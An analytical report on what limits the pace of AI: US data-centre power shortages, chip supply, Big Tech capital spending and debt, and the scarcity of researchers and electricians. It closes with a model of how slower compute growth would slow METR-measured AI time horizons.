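Regulators can respond to a shortage by temporarily halting new projects, as they have in Texas. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving large new data-centre connections in August 2026, pending an audit due in December. The state's environmental regulator separately stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed its reviews on 17 November. According to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the governor-elect has promised a new pause from January. Rystad Energy expects this pause to delay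 about 3 GW of the 121 GW of US additions forecast for 2027 to 2030 if it lasts until September 2027, and more than 10 GW if it lasts another year.

Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports a much larger figure from the analytics firm Orennia, which estimates that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new political risk after the November elections. That total includes projects that might never have gone ahead anyway. Rystad Energy estimates how much capacity a specific pause would delay, so its figure is the better guide to the near-term effect on AI.

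### Ten times and one half

Press reports have changed the meaning of some of the most alarming figures. TechRadar's article on power demand says that US data centres need ten times as much electricity as the supply can provide. That can't be right, because the insurance broker Howden, the source of the claim, estimates that data centres took up 5 per cent of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden was comparing growth rates. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data-centre power has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2 per cent. Over 25 years, those rates would raise data centres' share of capacity about 47-fold, from the 0.1 per cent that Howden gives for 2000 to about 5 per cent.

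Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58 per cent of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep their share of grid power at 5 per cent until 2030. The firm considers this unlikely. The calculation is not a forecast that construction will stop.

The claim that half of all data centres are in trouble has several versions:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers |
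|---|---|
| Industry research cited by ProLift | 30–50% of 16 GW of scheduled US capacity faces severe delay or cancellation |
| Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh | 50–60% of projects will miss developers' timelines of one to two years |
| Goldman Sachs | Only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term |
| Rystad Energy | Slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year |

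*Tech companies need more data centers*, by the crane and rigging company ProLift, gives a figure similar to the headline claim in Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). Arshad quotes Burke, and The Week's *Data centers* gives the Goldman Sachs estimate. Rystad Energy's estimate is the most useful of these because it separates late projects from those the firm never expected to see.

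A constant delay reduces capacity but not its growth rate. Suppose developers plan to add 30 per cent more capacity each year than the year before, and a third of each year's additions arrive one year late. Each year they then finish two-thirds of that year's plan and a third of the previous year's, or 92 per cent of what they had planned for that year. These additions still grow by 30 per cent a year. Growth slows only if delays get longer or more projects fail.

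The largest AI sites have grown very fast despite the delays. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 of them by satellite, and Tom's Hardware reports that their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, or almost threefold a year. The rate is partly so high because the agency selected projects that are now under construction or expanding. Still, developers added about 15 GW even with grid shortages.

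### Can developers generate their own power?

The main argument against a hard electricity limit is that AI companies can afford to build their own power supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt to build, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions. Powering one H100, a chip that costs about $30,000, would therefore require up to about $4,000 for its share of the plant and $2,000 for operation, or 20 per cent of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected power to cost 40 per cent of the chip price by 2030, because newer chips would draw twice as much power per dollar spent on them.

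Waiting for power is also expensive. At the 30 per cent annual depreciation rate in *GATE*, an idle H100 loses about $9,000 in value in a year. Paying the full $6,000 for private power would be worthwhile if it brought the chip into use at least eight months sooner. The break-even point is actually lower, because the owner would have to pay for grid electricity anyway.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that developers are planning their own gas plants because of grid delays. If they build and run all the plants announced so far, US emissions will rise by an amount equal to 10 per cent of the power sector's 2025 total. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites. In a Bloom Energy survey covered in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, more than six in ten developers said they plan to generate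 their own power if the grid can't supply it. Bloom Energy sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits from that answer.

On-site generation also has limits. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports shortages of skilled labour and equipment even at projects backed by large technology companies, and The Week and Tom's Hardware mention shortages of gas turbines and turbine blades. Gas plants also need pipelines, and state regulators in New Mexico blocked the one proposed for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project is delayed or cancelled. Local opposition is growing too. Arshad reports that voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

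Epoch AI's cost calculation assumes that developers can keep buying power equipment at roughly current prices, and Epoch warns that adding more than about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. Many individual sites can get around a slow grid connection by generating power on site. It is much less certain that every company can do this at once, because they would compete for the same turbines and construction workers.

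### Is the 2030 run still feasible?

Recent forecasts suggest that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of future power supply was too low. Rystad Energy now expects about 177 GW of US data-centre capacity by the end of 2029, nearly twice the 90 GW that Epoch AI expected for 2030. Subtracting 60 GW for other services, as Epoch AI did, leaves 117 GW for AI.

The International Energy Agency expects less growth, with about 120 GW of new data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of the decade, roughly what Rystad Energy expects in the United States alone. Three-quarters of the agency's 120 GW would be for AI. If half of that AI capacity were in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume, the country would gain 45 GW of AI capacity. The table applies both estimates to a company that controls a third of the capacity.

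| US capacity for AI | 80% of the company's capacity goes to one run | 25% goes to one run |
|---|---|---|
| 117 GW | 31 GW | 10 GW |
| 45 GW | 12 GW | 4 GW |

Three of the four results exceed the 6 GW that Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. If the run needed 16 GW, the top of EPRI's range, only the most favourable case would be enough. Developers could use less power by training for longer. None of the results accounts for the difficulty of training one model across several regions, though Google has already trained models across multiple sites.

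Epoch AI's conclusion has therefore held up better than its account of the bottlenecks. It was right that power and chips would be the tightest limits, but it expected packaging and memory, not leading-edge wafers, to hold back chip production. TSMC's assessment in October is also evidence against ranking power as a tighter limit than chips. The company reviewed its customers' finances, construction and electricity supply, sent a team to inspect US data centres, and still found that demand for chips exceeded what it could make. If power becomes the tighter limit, unused chips should start to pile up, which a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week warns could happen.

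### Estimating utilisation

The share of the limit in use depends almost entirely on what counts as the limit. For the table's data-centre rows, Rystad Energy's figures imply that US capacity will be about 80 GW at the end of 2026, if half of the additions it forecasts for 2029 and 2030 arrive in 2029. Depending on that split, capacity could be anywhere from 56 to 105 GW.

| Current use | Ceiling | Utilisation | Damping factor, 1 − R/Rmax |
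|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run, 2025 | All installed AI chips | 2.5% | 0.98 |
| Logic dies for AI, 2026 | All advanced logic dies | about 17% | 0.83 |
| TSMC's high-performance computing revenue | All TSMC revenue | 66% | 0.34 |
| AI chips bought now | Chips that suppliers can deliver now | 90–100% | 0–0.10 |
| US AI data centres, 2025 | US generating capacity | 0.4% | 0.996 |
| All US data centres, end of 2026 | US data-centre capacity, end of 2029 | 32–59% | 0.41–0.68 |
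| All US data centres, end of 2026 | US data-centre capacity, end of 2027 | 61–74% | 0.26–0.39 |
| Power used by data centres now | Firm power at finished sites now | 75–100% | 0–0.25 |

The most relevant limit for AI developers is what suppliers can deliver to them now at roughly current prices. For chips, a reasonable estimate is that developers are using 95 per cent of this amount, with a range of 90 to 100, because TSMC reports more demand than it can meet. For electricity, 90 per cent is plausible, with a wider range of 75 to 100. Power is very scarce in some places, but developers are still bringing large sites into use and can sometimes generate their own. Both figures are judgements, since no one publishes a direct measurement of either limit.

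Verhulst's factor fits these estimates poorly. At 95 per cent utilisation, it would reduce growth to a twentieth of its potential rate. If Epoch AI is right that installed chip capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, the continuous rate is 0.83, and the potential rate would have to be 20 times that, or 16.7. Capacity would then potentially grow about 18 million-fold a year, which is absurd. A sharp limit like the one in the minimum rule fits better, because buyers take nearly everything suppliers can deliver. The growth rate of supply is therefore much more informative than utilisation.

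### Who gets the scarce compute?

When demand exceeds supply, suppliers have to decide which customers to serve. TSMC says it doesn't favour particular customers while capacity is tight, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Utilities increasingly ration electricity by asking for money in advance. From January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. Filling that site with H100s would cost over $17 billion at Epoch AI's 2024 prices, so a company that intends to build can afford the collateral, but most speculators can't.

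AI companies also have to divide compute among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each used roughly a third of AI power. By mid-2026, Bloom Energy put the share for serving customers at more than half.

Suppose a company uses half of its compute to serve customers, its total compute grows 2.3-fold a year, and customer demand grows threefold a year, in line with the recent growth of AI companies' revenue.

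| Year | Total compute | Serving customers | Left for training and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 0.79 |

Compute for research grows by 60 per cent in the first year and then stops growing, although total compute is still more than doubling. The company could avoid this by limiting customers' use, raising prices or making its models use less compute. Usage limits and postponed training runs can therefore be signs of a compute shortage, but companies also limit use to control costs and delay training for safety reasons. The clearest sign would be a company devoting a falling share of its compute to research while its customers are still waiting for more capacity.

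## How do money and skilled people limit the pace of AI?

Money buys chips, electricity and labour, so a shortage of it can halt an expansion even when suppliers could meet the demand. How much a company can spend depends on the cash its existing business brings in, how much lenders and shareholders will add, and how much revenue the company and its funders expect from AI. Skilled people are harder to obtain in large numbers, because higher pay moves them between employers much faster than it increases their total number.

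### Capital spending and cash flow

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. By his figures, they invested about $250 billion in 2024, so their investment has grown an average of 1.7-fold a year. He thinks they will probably invest a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of only 37 per cent.

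Until recently these companies could pay for nearly everything from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that the four companies and Oracle had a combined operating cash flow of $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and invested $556.9 billion. This was the first shortfall in data going back to 2011. Their cash flow had risen by 29 per cent, while their capital spending had doubled.

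The table scales those nine months up to a full year and extrapolates the growth in cash flow. It compares the 37 per cent growth that Fitzgerald's forecast implies with the 71 per cent average since 2024.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Shortfall if spending grows 37% a year | Shortfall if spending grows 71% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $724 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| 2027 | $934 billion | $83 billion | $336 billion |
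| 2028 | $1,205 billion | $189 billion | $967 billion |

The shortfall is easy to finance at the slower pace, but at the faster pace it would reach about half of what all US companies with good credit ratings have borrowed through bonds so far in 2026. The five companies can save little more elsewhere, since they have already cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion. S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest investors in data centres to have negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) in 2026 and 2027, and to recover by 2029, according to 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

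### How much will lenders add?

The US Federal Reserve first examined this borrowing closely in November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies rose from under 6 per cent to about 31 per cent. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026) counts only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which sold $370.7 billion of bonds, a fifth of the US investment-grade total. These companies borrow far more than the shortfall in the table because they also pay dividends, repay old debts and invest in other companies.

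Seven large technology companies have also made over $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt. More than $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started. The rest is mainly contracts to pay for capacity whether or not the company uses it, and guarantees of chips' future value. Smaller developers can borrow against such commitments. The total is a maximum, spread over many years, so the Federal Reserve warns against comparing it directly with debt.

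Lenders are charging AI companies more. Meta has had to offer over 7 per cent interest a year, and some riskier data-centre companies over 9, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Companies usually sell fewer bonds when rates rise, as Vossos (2026) explains in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*. But in 2026 rates and bond sales have risen together because AI companies keep borrowing.

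Higher interest rates add relatively little to the cost of owning AI chips because the chips lose value so quickly. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips. At the 30 per cent depreciation rate in *GATE*, the chips lose $3 billion of their value in the first year. Interest adds $700 million at 7 per cent or $900 million at 9 per cent, so the higher rate raises the first-year cost by about 5 per cent, from $3.7 billion to $3.9 billion. A company that expects large revenue from the chips will barely notice. Being unable to borrow at any interest rate would limit it much more. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant and that some borrowers have shelved bond sales, but it doesn't name any of them. But an investor quoted by Reuters points out that buyers have asked for more AI bonds than the companies had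 to sell.

Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs expects the largest companies to fund 35 per cent of their capital spending in 2027 with bonds, about the same share as this year. If they spend a trillion dollars, that would be $350 billion in bonds. The Straits Times reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.2 trillion of borrowing by the technology sector. If that figure is right, it must cover many more borrowers or kinds of debt.

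### Does the revenue justify the spending?

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power, so their cloud revenue is a fair measure of what the new capacity earns. 央广网 reports quarterly revenue of $46 billion for Amazon's cloud business (up 39 per cent in a year), $33 billion for Microsoft's Azure (up 48 per cent) and $31 billion for Google Cloud (up 103 per cent). Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion higher at a yearly rate.

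The three companies plan to invest about $590 billion in 2026. Alphabet, quoted by Fitzgerald, puts 65 per cent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres lasting seven to 40. If all three companies divide their spending that way, and the buildings last 20 years, depreciation on this year's investment is $74 billion a year. An 8 per cent return for investors adds $47 billion. The total of $121 billion is less than the extra revenue, though that revenue must also pay for electricity and staff. If the servers last only three years, the total rises to $185 billion, which is more than the extra revenue. Chip lifespan therefore affects the financial ceiling much more than a couple of percentage points of interest.

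Some of the revenue is also less secure than it looks. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) describes circular financing, in which cloud companies and chip designers invest in smaller AI firms that then spend the money on the investors' chips or computing power. Such sales can continue only while the AI firms find enough customers or investors keep funding them. Vossos reports that OpenAI expects annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. That is less than a tenth of what the four largest investors will spend in 2026.

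Financial limits can tighten much faster than physical ones, because share prices, lending and expected revenue can all drop together, while a chip factory still exists after a bad quarter. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that the Federal Reserve compared the AI boom to investment in broadband in the late 1990s, which ended in a collapse. Investors have already reacted badly to the latest results, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. None of the four largest investors in AI cut its plans sharply in response.

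### How long before spending meets the size of the economy?

Even confident investors can't increase spending faster than the economy for ever. The four companies' $730 billion is about 2.3 per cent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. If GDP grows by 5 per cent a year before inflation is removed, their spending would reach these shares after the following times:

| Share of US GDP | Spending grows 71% a year | Spending grows 37% a year |
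|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 3.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 8.2 years |

All US business investment in buildings, equipment and software is about 14 per cent of GDP. Four companies could hardly invest 10 per cent of GDP by themselves, so growth of 71 per cent a year is unlikely to last beyond 2029. The calculation is rough because the companies also build abroad and not everything they build is for AI. It also omits other large investors such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

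If spending on compute reached a limit, purchases of compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. With spending growing 1.71-fold a year, purchases of compute grow 2.4-fold. If spending could grow only as fast as the economy, they would still grow 1.5-fold a year.

### A forecast from 2022

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that growth in training compute would soon slow. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and spreading a very large model over many processors caused congestion between them. CSET thought it almost certain that developers couldn't overcome all of these problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth rate.

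One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model of 2012, or 5.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found even faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. No budget could keep up with that rate for long. At constant compute prices, a training run costing $100 million would grow into one costing $1.7 trillion in four years. If compute became 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost would reach that level only about eight months later.

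Growth in training compute did slow, but not by much. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, an increase of 4.6-fold a year. At OpenAI's older rate, the 2025 run would have been about 75 times larger. CSET correctly predicted that the fastest trend couldn't continue. It also expected the slowdown to push researchers away from ever larger models and towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but the slowdown was too small to do that.

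All three obstacles were real, but companies overcame them by spending more. Chip suppliers expanded, and xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 H100s. Before ChatGPT, when CSET was writing, no AI product had yet persuaded investors to pay for training on this scale. CSET's cost argument assumed, in effect, that the limit on funding would stay roughly the same.

### The lead-time argument

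In September 2025, Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors are therefore likely to expand in steps of about tenfold, releasing products and checking the returns before they pay for the next step. Each step takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build:

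| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expanding a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

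From top to bottom, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035, which would cut average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

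Epoch AI's case for a delay is more convincing than its five-year estimate, which is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so an extra year per step adds less than two years. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate, but even if the second step includes the first step's extra year as well as its own, the total is only 2.6 years. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the increase at eight months per step and says it could be four, which would shorten the delay further.

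The argument also assumes that investors wait for results, but in 2026 they mostly haven't. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its current annual capital spending. Companies that order years ahead can have several steps under way at once, so a long lead time delays capacity without slowing its growth. But ordering further ahead is a bigger gamble, because a company whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year must order 4.8 times its present amount when delivery takes two years, and 23 times when it takes four. Long lead times probably slow growth mainly by requiring commitments so far beyond current revenue that some investors refuse.

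So far, resource limits have delayed particular projects more than they have reduced total spending. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in its latest quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft expects to receive part of that capacity in the first half of 2027. Oracle's plans are closer to Epoch AI's description of investors who pause between steps. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, 聯合新聞網 reports, and plans to fund later growth from its own earnings. But Epoch AI's forecast is about one laboratory's compute in the 2030s, so one year of spending by cloud companies can't confirm or refute it. Epoch AI also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two,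 as developers moved compute to them from other uses.

### Price's limit on the growth of science

Researchers are a limited resource too. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the seventeenth century, measured in either people or papers, and had grown about 100,000-fold. Another hundredfold increase would require more scientists than there are people. Because the society that supplies scientists and their funding grows more slowly than science, he expected the exponential growth to become logistic within a century.

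If one person in 200 is a scientist and the population doubles every 50 years, the formula for a rising ceiling shows when scientists would outnumber people. This would happen after 164 years if the number of scientists doubled every 15 years, or after 96 years if it doubled every ten. The number of scientists has to grow more slowly long before then, because people are also needed for other work, such as growing food.

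The growth of science has slowed since Price wrote, but it hasn't stopped. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz estimated in 2021 that scientific publications have grown by 4.1 per cent a year over the history of modern science, doubling about every 17 years. UNESCO's 2021 *Science Report* found that the number of researchers worldwide rose by 13.7 per cent between 2014 and 2018, three times as fast as the population. At that rate, the number of researchers doubles in about 22 years.

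Price's argument about budgets fits the United States well. Research and development took up about 2.8 per cent of US GDP in 1964 and about 3.5 per cent in the early 2020s, so for nearly 60 years research budgets have grown only a little faster than the economy. World science grew faster, partly because China and other countries built up research systems. This raised the limit on how large science could grow, much as industry raised the limit on England's population, but each country can make that transition only once.

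### More researchers for the same progress

A constant number of researchers may not be enough even for steady progress. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Transistor density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, as Moore's law predicts. The research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7 per cent a year. For the US economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, research effort would therefore have to double every 13 years, but the world's pool of researchers takes about 22 years to double. If nothing else changed, the growth rate would halve in a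 little over 30 years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so it counts expensive equipment as if it were extra people. The decline it finds in research productivity also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 35 per cent gain today adds far more transistors to a chip than a 35 per cent gain did in 1971, so each researcher now adds more transistors than before. Exponential growth, though, requires a steady percentage gain, and sustaining that gain in chips has taken much more research effort over time. If AI follows the same pattern, its laboratories will need fast-growing teams, or much more productive ones, to sustain exponential progress.

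### The market for AI researchers

The best AI researchers are scarce, and their pay reflects it. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, which would buy about 2,100 H100s. Meta expects to invest about $140 billion in 2026, so a researcher who made that investment 0.05 per cent more productive would be worth the money. As companies spend more on compute, they can justify paying more to the people who decide how to use it.

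The offers reflect a shortage of people with experience training very large models. Few places outside the leading companies have enough compute to teach this work. The offers don't mean that technology workers in general are scarce. Microsoft, for example, has offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees, according to Finance.ua.

Companies can't easily draw more people from universities either. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011. If every graduate joined industry, its intake would rise by only about 40 per cent, and universities would have nobody new to train the next generation. CSET recommended that governments put more effort into attracting and training researchers, instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power, and this advice has held up better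 than its forecast about compute.

### Electricians and builders

The skilled workers needed to build data centres are also scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, a US trade association, estimated that the construction industry needed 439,000 additional workers in 2025. That estimate may be high, because the association represents employers, who benefit when governments pay for training or admit more foreign workers. Electricians are a particular concern because a data centre is largely an electrical installation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US electricians will grow by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from about 820,000. Training an electrician through an apprenticeship takes four or five years.

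Suppose 50,000 of these electricians work on data centres and the amount of construction grows by 30 per cent a year. After five years, the work would need about 186,000 electricians, 136,000 more than at the start. At the projected rate, the whole profession would grow by only about 36,000 in that time, so some 100,000 would have to leave other work, such as wiring houses and factories. They would come if the pay were high enough, so this limit is less strict than it looks from the training figures. Builders can also assemble more of the equipment in factories, where each electrician gets more done. Epoch AI's lead times don't include training workers, so the real delays could be longer.

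### Why training raises the ceiling so slowly

Training a new researcher takes about four years of university and another five or six for a doctorate, twice as long as building a new chip factory, even by Epoch AI's estimate. Universities also can't double their intake whenever salaries jump, because they need experienced researchers to supervise the students, and companies are trying to hire those same researchers. Students who choose the subject because of this year's pay will reach the job market in the mid-2030s, when the shortage may be over.

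AI could raise this limit much faster. Once a system can do a research task reliably, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow, without spending a decade training each one. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and can recruit 10 per cent more each year. An AI system that saves each researcher a fifth of their time would add as much capacity as 250 new hires, who would take over two years to recruit. The extra research would, however, increase the laboratory's demand for chips. AI can't supplement electricians as easily, because software can plan a data centre's wiring but can't install it without capable robots.

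## How much would slower growth in compute slow AI progress?

If chips, electricity or money run short, developers' compute will grow more slowly, but AI progress may not slow proportionally. Whitfill and colleagues give the most detailed answer, which is that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If algorithms can improve without more compute, the same cut would slow progress by less, perhaps by a quarter. Progress since 2024 has sped up more than compute growth can explain, which supports a figure below a half.

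### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks while it times them. For each system, it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes people. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

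A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person. METR times people who come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. Someone who already knew the code would need less time, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### From compute to time horizons

The model of Whitfill and colleagues starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

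Y = F(A × T).

F can be any smooth function. Taking growth rates gives the decomposition used earlier to separate resource limits from failing techniques:

growth of Y = elasticity × (growth of T + growth of A).

The second equation describes research. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experimental compute raises that growth rate, and past progress lowers it. The two effects balance when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E, so in the long run

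growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at

elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that the elasticity has been constant, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. The table shows how slower compute growth would change the doubling time and the time needed for the horizon to grow from one hour to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

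| Compute growth, per year | Horizon doubles every | From one hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 8.8 months | 5.4 years |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 8.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 24 months | 14.7 years |

The last row is roughly what would happen if spending on compute could grow only as fast as the economy.

The slowdown would be gradual, because algorithms would keep improving for a while at close to their old pace. If λ is 1 and compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold, the rate of algorithmic progress would fall halfway to its new level in about seven months. If λ is smaller, this would take longer.

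The result depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. OpenAI's compute, its staff and its models' time horizons all rose steadily, so the trends alone can't show that compute caused the longer time horizons. The assumption also rules out AI that speeds up its own development without extra compute, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

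If the elasticity is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

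They fitted one slope to 30 data points, but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. The trend was fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but flattened somewhat at the top.

Part of that flattening may come from how Meta trained the models. Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the largest had far more parameters than the smallest but no more data, which uses compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same prediction error. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

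The slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This is reasonable support for the first equation, though it comes from only two model families. It doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models with identical algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve.

### The forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, as reported by the technology news site The Information. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

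Slower growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive a year late, and one expected at the start of 2033 would arrive five years late. Systems reach a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability well after they reach it at 50 per cent, so the 80 per cent milestone is delayed more.

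The move from 2029 to 2033 implies that growth falls to roughly a quarter of its earlier rate, a much sharper slowdown than a halving. The forecast then depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. If OpenAI kept up its old growth for one more year, it would make four years' worth of the slower progress in that year and reach every later milestone three years sooner. A plan to spend more therefore changes the forecast mainly by prolonging fast growth. A company gains less if it buys more chips now but stops expanding at the same date.

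### Adding researchers and falling returns

One appendix adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. It weights their labour at 0.67 and compute at 0.33, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The result hardly changes, even though labour has twice the weight of compute, because compute counts both in experiments and directly in training, and because 1.6-fold growth in staff adds little compared with fourfold growth in compute. The small difference is therefore not evidence that labour is unimportant. If the effective number of researchers grew much faster, for instance because AI did part of their work, the same equation would give a milder slowdown.

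A second appendix lets the elasticity fall as compute grows. This fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and lengthens the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50 per cent reliability from two years to seven. A falling elasticity is the same thing as paradigm saturation, so this version combines a resource limit with a weakening technique. Two model families are too few to establish that the technique is weakening, but the forecast depends heavily on whether it is.

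### Faster progress since 2024

METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, instead of every seven. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's November update the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

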